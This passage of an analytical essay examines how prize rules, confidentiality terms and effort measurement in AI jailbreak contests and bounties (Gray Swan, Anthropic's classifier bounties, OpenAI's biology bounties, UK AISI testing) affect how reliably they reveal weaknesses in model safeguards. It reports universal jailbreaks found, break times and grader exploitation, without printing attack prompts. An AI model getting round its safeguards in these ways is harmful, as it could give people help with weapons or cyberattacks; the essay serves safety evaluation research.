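The 34% is therefore the product of two rates: 78% of active players opened the last challenge, and 44% of those solved it. Difficulty explains the low figure much better than dropping out does, at least among active players. The 47 who never opened the last challenge had all solved fewer than ten challenges, and only one of the 46 similar players who opened it solved it. At that rate, the 47 would have added one more success. If they had instead matched the 44% rate, about 20 more people would have solved it, and the overall rate would have been 43%.

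Counting the last challenge towards the ten slightly exaggerates the contrast between the two groups. Opening a challenge is also a weak sign of effort. Some of the 96 people who opened the last challenge without solving it may have spent days on it, and others may have only read the description.

### Paying for something other than a break

Several organisers have tried to reward hard successes as well as easy ones. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest with a $10,000 prize pool in which teams attacked an email assistant behind various defences. Teams earned bonus points for being among the first to solve a level and for solving a level that few others solved. The second bonus gives teams a reason to work on hard levels. It also gives them a reason to keep their methods secret, even if no rule forbids sharing,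 because a team can lose points when others solve the same level.

A contest in Nasr, Carlini and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) paid $200 for the shortest working prompt on each challenge, and other players could take the prize by finding a shorter one. Unlike a prize for the first success, this gives people a reason to continue after someone has succeeded, but it directs them towards shortening an attack that already works. The contest also had seven ranked prizes, from $8,000 down to $250. Each success scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) in the prompt, so shortening hardly mattered for these prizes. Cutting a prompt from 50 tokens to 40 raised its score from 4,950 to 4,960, while a success on another challenge could add almost 5,000. In the 29 situations where the researchers compared them, human contestants collectively succeeded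 every time and an automated search succeeded in 69%.

An organiser can also require attacks to work reliably. In one of its 2025 contests, Gray Swan accepted an attack only if it worked in all of several test cases, and about 7% of submissions passed. In the late 2025 contest, where one success was enough, 12.8% passed. The tasks were different, so the stricter rule may not explain the lower pass rate. But when one success is enough, a player who retries an unreliable attack until it happens to work earns as much as one who finds a reliable attack.

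The mobile industry association GSMA controls participants' effort directly in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*. The event runs in 25-minute sessions, and every participant attacks every model in turn, so no model gets less attention because it looks difficult. However, nobody can spend a week on one idea, and ties go to the player with the higher success rate, which discourages attempts that might fail.

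At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2025, Gray Swan offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks that most impressed a panel of judges. *DEF CON 33* promised to reward creativity and persistence over speed. This is one of the few rules that pay directly for a new method, but an attack can be original and entertaining without being dangerous. Gray Swan's weekly challenges reward attempts as well as successes. According to *Proving Ground*, players earn ten points for each break, but they can keep up a streak by attempting a challenge each week, and each behaviour they attempt adds a skill label to their profile.

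| Contest | Reward rule | What players see of others' work | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge | One point per model and behaviour, with ties broken by speed | Leaderboards, but no attacks until 30 days after the end | People reuse one method and don't look for a second |
| LLMail-Inject | Bonuses for early solves and for levels few teams solve | Not stated | Teams hurry, and keep solutions to hard levels secret |
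| Nasr and colleagues' contest | $200 for the shortest working prompt, plus ranked prizes | Not stated | People polish attacks that already work |
| GSMA's challenge | Most tasks completed in short sessions | Not stated | People choose quick, safe attacks |
| DEF CON 33 | Judges' favourites | The winners, after the contest | People prefer showy attacks to dangerous ones |
| Proving Ground | Points, streaks and skill labels | A global leaderboard | People make token attempts |

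In the laboratory experiments, leaderboards changed how long people searched, and they could do the same in these competitions. None of these organisers has run the same contest with and without a leaderboard.

### How much depends on a few people

In the late 2025 contest, the 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts and had a similar share of the successes. They averaged about 4,800 attempts each, while the other 414 averaged about 79. The total number of participants, 464, is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly they searched for successful attacks.

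The most widely effective attacks came from few participants. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all by one participant, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other groups also had a single author each. The contest might have missed its most general attack if that one participant behind the largest group had not entered.

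The ten leaders of the spring 2025 contest produced 14% of all breaks and won 31% of the prize money. The scoring rule limited how far ahead anyone could get, because a player who had broken every model on every behaviour could not raise their total, even if they knew other methods. This may partly explain why the breaks look less concentrated than in the later contest.

This also affects how an organiser should spend its money. Paying $100 to each of 50 newcomers attracts some who may become next year's leaders. In the short run, though, recruiting one more exceptional player could do more to uncover general attacks than hundreds of new registrations.

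### Copying and holding back

The spring 2025 rules required players to keep their attacks private until 30 days after the contest. Some bounties require permanent secrecy, so this embargo is comparatively short. It protects players from rivals who might reuse their work, though it can't stop friends from talking. In *Gray Swan AI*, a participant in the 2024 championship describes a race for first-break prizes and a surprising amount of camaraderie.

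The groups of similar attacks are a rough test of how much players copied each other. If the best attacks had circulated, several players should have submitted nearly identical versions. In four of the five groups, the attacks all came from one player. The fifth contained 19 attacks from nine players. They may have shared the idea, or, as Dziemian and colleagues suggest, they may all have known the same familiar technique. So there is little sign that the most general attacks spread, although this test would miss a player who thoroughly rewrote a borrowed attack.

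Players reused their own attacks. On several models, successes began to rise faster after between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because players had found an attack that worked and were applying it to new targets. The organisers removed exact duplicates of an attack on the same model and behaviour, but an attack with one altered word still counted as new.

None of these organisers has published figures on attacks that players held back until late. Prizes for speed discourage holding back, since a player who waits could lose a $300 bounty or a tie. The $200 prize for the shortest prompt may encourage it, because an early entry gives rivals more time to beat it. In the late 2025 contest, successes on each model rose roughly in line with attempts throughout. The graph can't rule out stockpiling, because it counts attempts instead of days and so wouldn't show a rush of attempts and successes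 on the final evening. Gray Swan could check directly by measuring the delay between a player's first working attempt and the submission, since its players saw an agent's response before they submitted an attack for judging.

Regular contests give players another reason to delay submitting attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection, lists five further rounds of the prompt injection contest between early 2026 and August. After the first contest, Gray Swan gave the AI companies the attacks on their own models, so an attack submitted in June may no longer work in August. Suppose a player knows two ways to break the same model on the same behaviour. If only the first earns a point, the player can submit one and save the other for the next round. The company then learns about one weakness and remains exposed to the other. Rewarding a second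 method, if it is truly different, would remove this incentive. Gray Swan's $10,000 prize for wrongly refused requests already had a similar requirement that each of a player's examples be meaningfully distinct from the rest.

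## What AI companies' jailbreak bounties report

Gray Swan's contests compare many models, while a company's bounty on its own safeguards usually tests only whether anyone can get past them. The company also decides how much of the results to publish. Anthropic has released figures from several such bounties since 2024. Most tested its constitutional classifiers, separate AI models that monitor a user's requests and the main model's answers and block anything that seems to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

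### The first bounty and the public demonstration

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private bounty in which people tried to make a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then put an updated system online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions. One team found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's blog post about the research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

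| | Private bounty, 2024 | Public demonstration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | By application | Open to all |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The demonstration doesn't prove that an open crowd does better than invited red teamers, because the two groups attacked different systems. The system in the private bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical and probably harder to get past. The updated version used in the demonstration raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. People in the demonstration could also have their answers graded automatically while they worked, while those in the bounty could usually resubmit a report only once.

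Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days of the demonstration. Four teams did so on the sixth and seventh days, so a five-day demonstration would have recorded no complete success. On the third day, Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 for the first to clear every question and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. The successes came after the announcement, but participants had also had more time to learn how the system behaved, so it's unclear from the timing whether the money helped. Anthropic named the winners, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* quotes one of them, so they gained a public credential as well as a prize.

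The count of 339 participants may be too low. Anthropic's chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, which suggests that the total leaves out anyone who tried that question but never passed it.

Both searches cost little per hour of work. Excluding survey fees, the private bounty paid about $92,000, or $19 per estimated hour. The demonstration paid about $15 an hour, and all of the money went to four teams. By comparison, Feffer and colleagues found that some organisers paid experts $200 an hour. The hours are uncertain because Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs and participants' own reports. Their 90% interval for the private bounty is 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

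### Payment for half the detail

In the private bounty, an answer earned money if a grading model judged that it contained at least half of what a model without safeguards would have given. The payment rose with the number of questions answered, so the bounty also paid for jailbreaks that worked on only some of the ten questions. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six. Willison (2025) was disappointed that the goal was a single jailbreak for every question, since one that worked on some of them would still reveal gaps.

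Sharma and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unprotected model gave. No report answered more than five questions by that standard. But Anthropic wasn't paying anyone to meet it, and participants learned only which answers had passed the halfway mark, so they couldn't tell how close they were to meeting it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people might have found more powerful attacks with enough incentive.

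The payment rule also affected where people looked for weaknesses. Most of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading instead of defeating the safeguards, with answers that earned points but would have been much less useful to an attacker. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers were stronger than the grading, which is plausible. But because some of the 4,720 hours went into looking for flaws in the grading, the classifiers faced fewer than 4,720 hours of serious attack.

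One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it had worked because of an error in how Anthropic had set up the system, so Sharma and colleagues didn't count it against the classifiers. This is a fair way to evaluate a classifier, but an attacker could exploit a setup error too.

### Twenty-one findings in four systems

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports bounties on four later systems. The first had separate classifiers for requests and answers. The second used an exchange classifier, which evaluates each answer together with the request. The third, a two-stage system, screened every exchange with a low-compute classifier and sent suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The fourth, which Anthropic calls production-grade, used a very low-compute check on the main model's internal activity for its first screening.

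There were now eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer at least six of them with half the detail of an unprotected model. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the counts, assuming findings occur independently.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries (95% interval) | Hours to find, as reported by the finders |
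|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 27 on average for the four that answered every question |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1 to 32) | 100 for the one that answered every question |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (3 to 21) | 33 on average |
| Production-grade | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 30 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the exchange classifier is substantially more robust than the separate classifiers, because people found less than half as many vulnerabilities per query in it. But the counts are too small to support this on their own. The exchange classifier received about 25% of the queries sent to the two systems and had two of the 15 vulnerabilities found. If both systems were equally robust, it would have about 3.7 on average, and two or fewer about one time in four.

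The same calculation for the separate classifiers and the production-grade system gives about one time in seven. Combining the three later systems gives stronger evidence. They had eight findings in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Something probably improved between the first system and the later ones, unless the findings came in clusters. One skilled person can account for several findings, as happened in Gray Swan's contests, and clusters make large gaps more likely to arise by chance.

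Query counts are also a poor measure of effort, because one person might spend an hour writing a single query while another sends hundreds with a script. Cunningham and colleagues excluded people whose queries the classifiers rarely blocked, since they might have been using their access for something other than red teaming. This makes the counts more meaningful, but the remaining queries could still have taken very different amounts of effort.

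The discovery times need similar care because they include only people who succeeded. The person who found the one vulnerability in the production-grade system reported spending 30 hours on it, while everyone who attacked that system spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total. The exchange classifier's high figure is also fragile because it rests on two vulnerabilities. One took 100 hours to find, but the other must have taken less than 30, because Cunningham and colleagues report that every other system's quickest discovery took less time than the production-grade system's.

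Cunningham and colleagues didn't apply the same standard for universal jailbreaks to all four systems either. For the first two, they counted attacks that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model, and found four against the first system and one against the second. For the two-stage system, they report only that no attack in the bounty answered every question with detail similar to an unprotected model's. That standard is harder to meet, so one or more of the five vulnerabilities could have counted as universal under the earlier one. For the production-grade system, they returned to the half-detail standard, and no attack met it.

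### How the bounty changed between systems

Anthropic revised the bounty before testing the two-stage and production-grade systems. Each revision could have changed the number of findings even if the safeguards had stayed the same.

| Change | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| The maximum reward rose to $35,000 | People search for longer, or more skilled people take part |
| Universal jailbreaks earned more, and narrower attacks less | People aim for universal jailbreaks and may not finish or report an attack that answers six questions |
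| Access no longer used up credits | People send more queries, which lowers the number of findings per query |
| Participants received sample questions and their grading rubrics | People waste less time on answers that won't count |
| Four of the eight questions were new | The test becomes easier or harder |
| Participants had to document how they developed an attack | Reports take longer to write, and some people may not bother |

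The new questions alone could have made a large difference. In the 2024 bounty, more than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, and only four included one to the hardest. The model protected by the classifiers also changed, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 and then Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Cunningham and colleagues think the classifiers matter much more than the model.

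Some differences probably made the later tests harder to pass. Anthropic started its May 2025 bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with people from the 2024 programme, and anyone who stayed for the later rounds would have had more practice against this kind of safeguard. A low count from experienced attackers is stronger evidence that a safeguard works than the same count from beginners. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many people returned, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this.

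The rules changed least between the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier, although chance alone could produce a difference as large as the one between them one time in four. The combined comparison has more findings, but it can't separate the effect of better classifiers from that of a different bounty.

### Why the bonus for detail matters

One of Anthropic's new rules addressed the weakness that Sharma and colleagues had identified. It multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional answer that was at least 75% as detailed as an unprotected model's. One such answer would add $1,000 to a $20,000 reward, and eight would raise it to about $29,500 if the multipliers compound.

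Detail is important because a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a multiple-choice test of advanced science. It scored 74% normally, 49% under one jailbreak and 32% under another. Guessing would score 25%. Someone who used the second jailbreak would have got past the safeguards but lost most of the expertise that made the model dangerous.

A company therefore needs to know whether any jailbreak gets past its safeguards and leaves the model's ability intact. A bounty that pays nothing more once an answer has half the detail gives people no reason to find out. Someone with a working attack would earn more by submitting it and starting on another question than by improving the answers. If the company then sees only mediocre answers, it can't tell whether better ones were impossible or whether people didn't try for them because they wouldn't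 be paid more. The two jailbreaks differed a lot in how much they reduced the model's ability, and Cunningham and colleagues infer that attackers could probably develop others that reduce it less.

With the bonus, extra effort still stops paying, but at 75% instead of 50%. The bonus also relies on a rubric, so people can still earn money by matching the rubric instead of giving useful instructions. Publishing the rubrics might make this easier. Cunningham and colleagues found that publishing them improved the quality of submissions, but don't say whether it also increased exploitation of the grading.

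### Universal jailbreaks that the bounty missed

No one in the bounty on the two-stage system found a jailbreak that got it to answer all the questions in full detail. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, though this required substantial effort and automated tools.

Participants in Anthropic's bounty sent 569,000 queries and could earn up to $35,000. They found no universal jailbreak, but the system had more than one. This is the clearest evidence in Anthropic's published results that a bounty can miss the flaws it was set up to find. The null result reflected the participants' skills, tools and incentives as well as the strength of the system.

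Cunningham and colleagues don't explain why the experts succeeded. They thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and FAR.AI for testing versions of the system, but don't say who found these jailbreaks. Access to automation is unlikely to fully explain the experts' success, because bounty participants could also run scripts against the model. Pay may have contributed, since a bounty participant who spent weeks building an automated attack would have earned nothing if it failed.

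The footnote is also a reason to be more cautious about the result for the production-grade system. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in that system either, but they sent only 198,000 queries, about a third as many as in the same kind of search that missed the two-stage system's jailbreaks. The production-grade system may well be stronger, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether similar experts attacked it. Anthropic's summary for general readers states that "no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak" in the production-grade system and doesn't mention the experts' success against the two-stage one.

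The classifiers may still be useful even though the experts succeeded. If specialists with automated tools had to work hard, most people who want dangerous information would probably fail. This supports the claim that universal jailbreaks take a lot of effort to find, which is more modest than the claim that nobody has found one.

Experts working outside a bounty have also broken OpenAI's safeguards quickly. In six hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. They were designed to protect against cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show how OpenAI's biological safeguards would have fared.

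### The thousand hours before Fable 5's release

In the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic explains the source of its figure of over 1,000 hours of bounty testing. There were two bounties, both covering cyberattacks and not weapons. The public one, run with Gray Swan, targeted Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Only the private one, which was smaller, targeted Fable 5 itself.

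| Test | Target | Effort | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two, each for one simple task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | One difficult task and several simpler ones |
| 10a Labs, a contractor | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | None |
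| Anthropic's automated red teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks |

Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 attempts took "on the order of" 1,000 hours, a rougher figure than the hours in its classifier papers. Trajectory Labs achieved more in about ten days than the public did in those 1,000 hours, although it started with an attack it had developed on an earlier version of the safeguards. None of the tests in the table produced a universal jailbreak.

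The bounty also denied participants some of the tools that a real attacker would have. They had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards had blocked them. Anthropic's automated red teamer could do that, and it still completed some tasks. Anthropic lists these restrictions among its reasons for caution. They matter more because automated tools had helped experts find the universal jailbreaks in the two-stage classifier system.

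After 2,000 submissions without a success, Anthropic continued the private bounty as red teaming paid by the hour, saying that the task was difficult and that it wanted to keep participants engaged. The economic stopping rule predicts that participants will quit after repeated failures. Hourly pay removes that reason to quit, but it also pays people who make only a token effort. The change would be informative if Anthropic published the number of attempts per person before and after it, with some measure of their quality.

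### OpenAI's biology bounties

In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak that got its model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. A second prize of $10,000 would go to the first team to get all ten answered with several jailbreaks. OpenAI (2025) offered the same prizes for GPT-5 the following month, and the terms changed in 2026.

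| Announced | Top reward | Questions | Entry | Confidentiality agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $25,000 | 10 | Application or invitation | Yes |
| August 2025 | $25,000 | 10 | Application or invitation | Yes |
| April 2026 | $25,000 | 5 | Application or invitation | Yes |
| July 2026 | $50,000 | Not given | Application | Yes |

For the April round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward at $25,000 but cut the number of questions from ten to five, which could make the prize much easier to win. If a jailbreak has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it has an 11% chance of working on all ten but a 33% chance of working on all five. Real questions probably aren't independent, and OpenAI may have chosen harder ones. Still, red teamers could have searched more persistently for the same reward just because success looked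 more likely.

The agreements in the first three rounds covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so participants couldn't tell each other what they had found. Only the first universal jailbreak would win the top reward, and unless OpenAI announced a win, participants couldn't know whether someone had already claimed it. In theory, this combination of rules discourages people from continuing after they fail, although Deck and Kimbrough's subjects often continued anyway.

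On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The announcement doesn't mention how many people had taken part, how long they had searched, or whether anyone had won the earlier prize. Without results from the earlier rounds, outsiders can't tell why OpenAI doubled the reward. It may have received too few good attempts, or it may have thought that a more capable model called for a harder search.

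OpenAI's own records could provide unusually good evidence on how pay affects effort. Testing of GPT-5.5 ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, and the higher reward applied to GPT-5.5 for the last 18 days. The model was the same before and after the increase, and OpenAI kept the bounty's original scope. OpenAI could therefore compare attempts and hours per person in the two periods to estimate how much extra searching the higher reward produced. A deadline can also cause a rush, and GPT-5.6 became available as a second target when the reward rose, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would be closer to a test of pay than anything in the announcements.

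The reward still competes with OpenAI's bounty for conventional security flaws, which pays up to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The two jobs need different skills, but someone who can do both has a financial reason to look for security flaws instead, especially if they are eventually allowed to publish them.

### People who don't take part

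A bounty's published results describe people who accepted its terms. For the 2024 bounty, Anthropic received 800 applications. Claude 3 Opus, a model, scored most applicants' answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people. Only 183 of them became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Sharma and colleagues don't explain what happened to the other 222. Some may have been too busy, some may have tried a few queries and decided the task was hopeless, and some may have objected to the conditions.

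Each of these explanations calls for a different response. Higher pay might keep busy people, and a planted flaw or an hourly wage might help those who think success is impossible. None of these would do much for someone who refuses to give up the right to publish. The later bounties that Cunningham and colleagues describe added explicit terms on how Anthropic may store and use participants' data, which could put off people who don't want their methods to become training material. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many people left because of these terms.

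Complaints on Hacker News about OpenAI's confidentiality agreement are weak evidence that it deterred people from taking part, since those who complained might have signed it anyway.

The evidence is better that entry conditions reduce how much people search for jailbreaks. Anthropic states that verification requirements and the short time available limited the number of attempts in its private Fable 5 bounty. That bounty received 2,000 submissions, while the public one received about 100,000 attempts. The two programmes differed in other ways and may have counted attempts differently, so the verification requirements can't account for the whole gap. Still, the model Anthropic was about to release received far less public attention than the substitute used in the public bounty.

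## Estimating safety and capability from a search of unknown effort

Outside experts found universal jailbreaks in one of Anthropic's classifier systems after bounty participants had found none. When red teamers make little effort, estimates of both safeguards and capabilities are usually too reassuring, and outsiders rarely know by how much. In the contest between Ines and Paul, when the prize was the same and no jailbreak was found, the chance that one existed was 20% under one set of rules and 6% under another.

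Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured how much the quality of a search can matter. Their team at FAR.AI tested 1,000 attacks that a program assembled at random from a pool of known components and 500 that one experienced red teamer assembled from the same pool. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas of misuse.

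| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert search |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (2%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

One person's judgement raised the yield 12-fold for Grok 4.5 and 26-fold for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But both searches ranked the models in the same order, so a weak search may be enough to compare models even when it badly underestimates how vulnerable each one is.

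### When safeguards look too weak

A verified jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail, whatever the finder's motives, but incentives can inflate the number of jailbreaks or their success rate. If an organiser pays for every success, people have reason to submit many variations on one idea. Attacks that have already worked on other models can raise the success rate against a model added late, as may have happened to o3 in Gray Swan's contest.

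Testing with known attacks can also make a system look safer than it is. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that some developers may train a system to recognise the features of a jailbreak and refuse, even when the request is harmless. Such a system would do well against familiar attacks but might do much worse against new ones.

Academic researchers also have reason to report high success rates, since a powerful attack attracts more attention. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) wrote that most jailbreak papers claimed highly effective attacks, often with success rates near 100%, and that substantial exaggeration was perhaps more common than not. They blamed the lack of a good standard test, which left researchers to design their own. They also found that jailbreaks tended to make models less capable.

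This loss of capability is now less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of similarly capable models without safeguards. Timm and colleagues cite research from 2026 that found the loss disappears as models become more capable. But Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 showed large losses, so the loss probably also depends on the jailbreak.

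Automated grading can bias success rates in either direction. Timm and colleagues compared their grader with human judgements of 600 responses and found that it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those rates applied to every model, the grader would count about 394 successes when 500 of 1,000 attacks succeeded, and about 30 when only 10 did, with 23 of those 30 being errors. It would therefore make weak safeguards look stronger than they are and strong safeguards look weaker. The rule that a universal attack must work on 75% of requests largely prevents the second error, because a few false positives can't lift an attack to that threshold.

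### Findings per query or hour

When a search finds nothing, its yield is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If findings arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding nothing in T hours is e^(−λT). That chance falls to 5% when

λ = 3.0 ÷ T

Participants spent about 1,700 hours on Anthropic's production-grade classifier system without finding a universal jailbreak. With 95% confidence, the discovery rate was at most one per 570 hours, because any higher rate would have produced at least one finding more than 95% of the time.

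This result is weaker than it may seem, because if the true rate were at that limit, another 1,700 hours of work by the same people would have a 95% chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak.

The limit also applies only to that group, searching in that way. A team that worked ten times as fast might need only 57 hours per jailbreak. How the hours are divided also matters, because 1,700 hours could mean 170 people working ten hours each or 17 people working 100 hours each. If a jailbreak takes one person 40 hours to develop, the first group would never find it, while the second might find it several times. The formula can't distinguish these searches, whether effort is counted in hours or queries, because it is based on the assumption that every hour or query has the same chance of success.

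Timm and colleagues measure effort in dollars. They multiply the price of one attempt by the number of attempts needed to test each candidate attack, and by the number of candidates an attacker would try before one proved universal. They then raise the estimated cost to account for near-duplicates. Ten working attacks that share one idea are harder to find than ten unrelated ones, because a random search has to come across that idea.

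For the models with no universal jailbreak, they apply the same 95% limit and conclude that finding one would cost at least $14,200. This estimate covers only attackers who draw at random from the same pool, not those who use more expensive methods that adapt to the target. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 system card that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those attacks, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones. The leaderboard's null result for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore better evidence about familiar attacks than about determined experts.

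Even with a fixed pool, the cost depends on how the attacker searches. A careful attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and runs the full test of 103 only if at least half succeed. Timm and colleagues estimate that this attacker would typically pay $164 for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 and $393 for one of Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who ran the full test on every candidate would pay $925 for Grok and about $3,300 for Gemini. These estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they exclude the labour of building them.

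### Hours to first success

AISI also measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The table combines times from AISI, The Decoder, Penligent and a talk by AISI researcher Xander Davies (*State of Jailbreaks*, 2025).

| System | Type of misuse | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two systems released six months apart | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two systems | Biological | Over 7 hours |
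| A single model | Biological | About 5 hours |
| The same single model | Other harmful content | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before release | Cyberattacks | Hours, in some rounds |

These times are easier to interpret than a crowd's total hours, because the searchers are known to be skilled and continue until they succeed. They also show how much one model's protection can vary between types of misuse. A company that published only the biological figure would make its safeguards look about 30 times stronger than the figure for other content suggests.

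Disclosure affects the measure directly. AISI explains that the 10-minute jailbreak of the earlier system used a publicly known vulnerability, while the later system required a new attack. The 10 minutes therefore don't include the time the original finder spent. When someone publishes a jailbreak, the next expert needs less time even though the safeguards haven't changed. If a company keeps it secret, the next expert may have to discover it again.

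The time one attack takes is also a very imprecise measure of a system's strength. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, one success after seven hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from 2 to more than 270 hours (95% interval). Two equally strong systems would produce times that differ by a factor of 40 or more about once in 20 comparisons. AISI's evidence of improvement is stronger than this calculation suggests, because AISI also knows why the second attack took longer. But evaluators could get much better estimates by having several experts attack each system separately.

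An estimate of the time experts need to succeed would also have to count those who fail. Suppose two experts succeed after 5 and 10 hours, and a third gives up after 30. The two who succeeded took an average of 7.5 hours. Dividing all 45 hours by the two successes gives 22.5 hours, which is a better estimate if the chance of success is the same in every hour.

Experts improve with practice, so the extra time they need to break a newer system may understate how much its safeguards have improved. Results also go out of date when developers update their systems. The Decoder reported that AISI could not verify how well GPT-5.5's safeguards worked after OpenAI's updates.

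### The price at which someone reports a flaw

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw. If someone sells a working flaw for $5,000, the cost to break is at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the flaw for the same price. If a company offers $5,000 for every new flaw, fixes each one, and eventually receives no more reports, it can claim that the cost to break is at least $5,000.

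To avoid overpaying, the company would start with a low reward and raise it over time. The person who could find a flaw most cheaply would have to report it before the reward rose high enough to attract a rival. Later researchers explored using auctions to measure how hard a flaw is to find.

Both limits depend on assumptions that may not hold for jailbreaks. The upper limit assumes the finder would sell to a criminal for the same price. A red teamer who accepts $20,000 and public credit from a company might refuse any amount from a criminal, so the reward could be lower than an attacker's cost.

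The lower limit assumes that everyone who could profit from the reward would try for it. For someone who cares about money and credit, a search is worthwhile if

reward + value of credit ≥ cost of the search ÷ chance of success

A ban on publication makes an unclaimed bounty weaker evidence of security. Suppose a company offers $25,000 and lets finders publish, which is worth another $15,000 to them. If nobody claims the bounty, the company can infer that nobody expected to find a jailbreak for less than $40,000. If it bans publication, it can infer only that nobody expected to find one for less than $25,000. If signing the confidentiality agreement would also stop people from publishing related work worth $10,000, that figure falls to $15,000.

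These limits also depend on how likely people thought they were to succeed. Someone who wrongly thought a jailbreak was impossible wouldn't have searched at any of these prices. The company also learns nothing about the cost from people who never heard about the bounty or couldn't enter it.

A bounty can also go unclaimed because a flaw is worth more to an attacker than the reward. Schechter assumed that criminals would offer less than the reward. He also wanted companies to accept anonymous reports, so that someone who bought a flaw cheaply could resell it to the company. AI companies' identity checks and confidentiality agreements make this difficult.

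Outsiders need to know whether anyone has claimed a reward before they can treat its size as an upper or lower bound on the strength of the safeguards. Without that information, they can infer little about OpenAI's safeguards from the size of its biological bounty.

### Overlap between independent teams

If two teams search the same system independently, the overlap between their findings can indicate how much both have missed. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains the method, called capture-recapture, with an example from wildlife biology. A biologist catches 41 frogs, marks them and releases them. A week later, the biologist catches 62 frogs, and 6 of them have marks. The number of frogs in the pond is roughly

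first catch × second catch ÷ number caught twice = 41 × 62 ÷ 6 ≈ 424

Adding one to each of the three numbers and subtracting one from the result gives a better estimate, 377.

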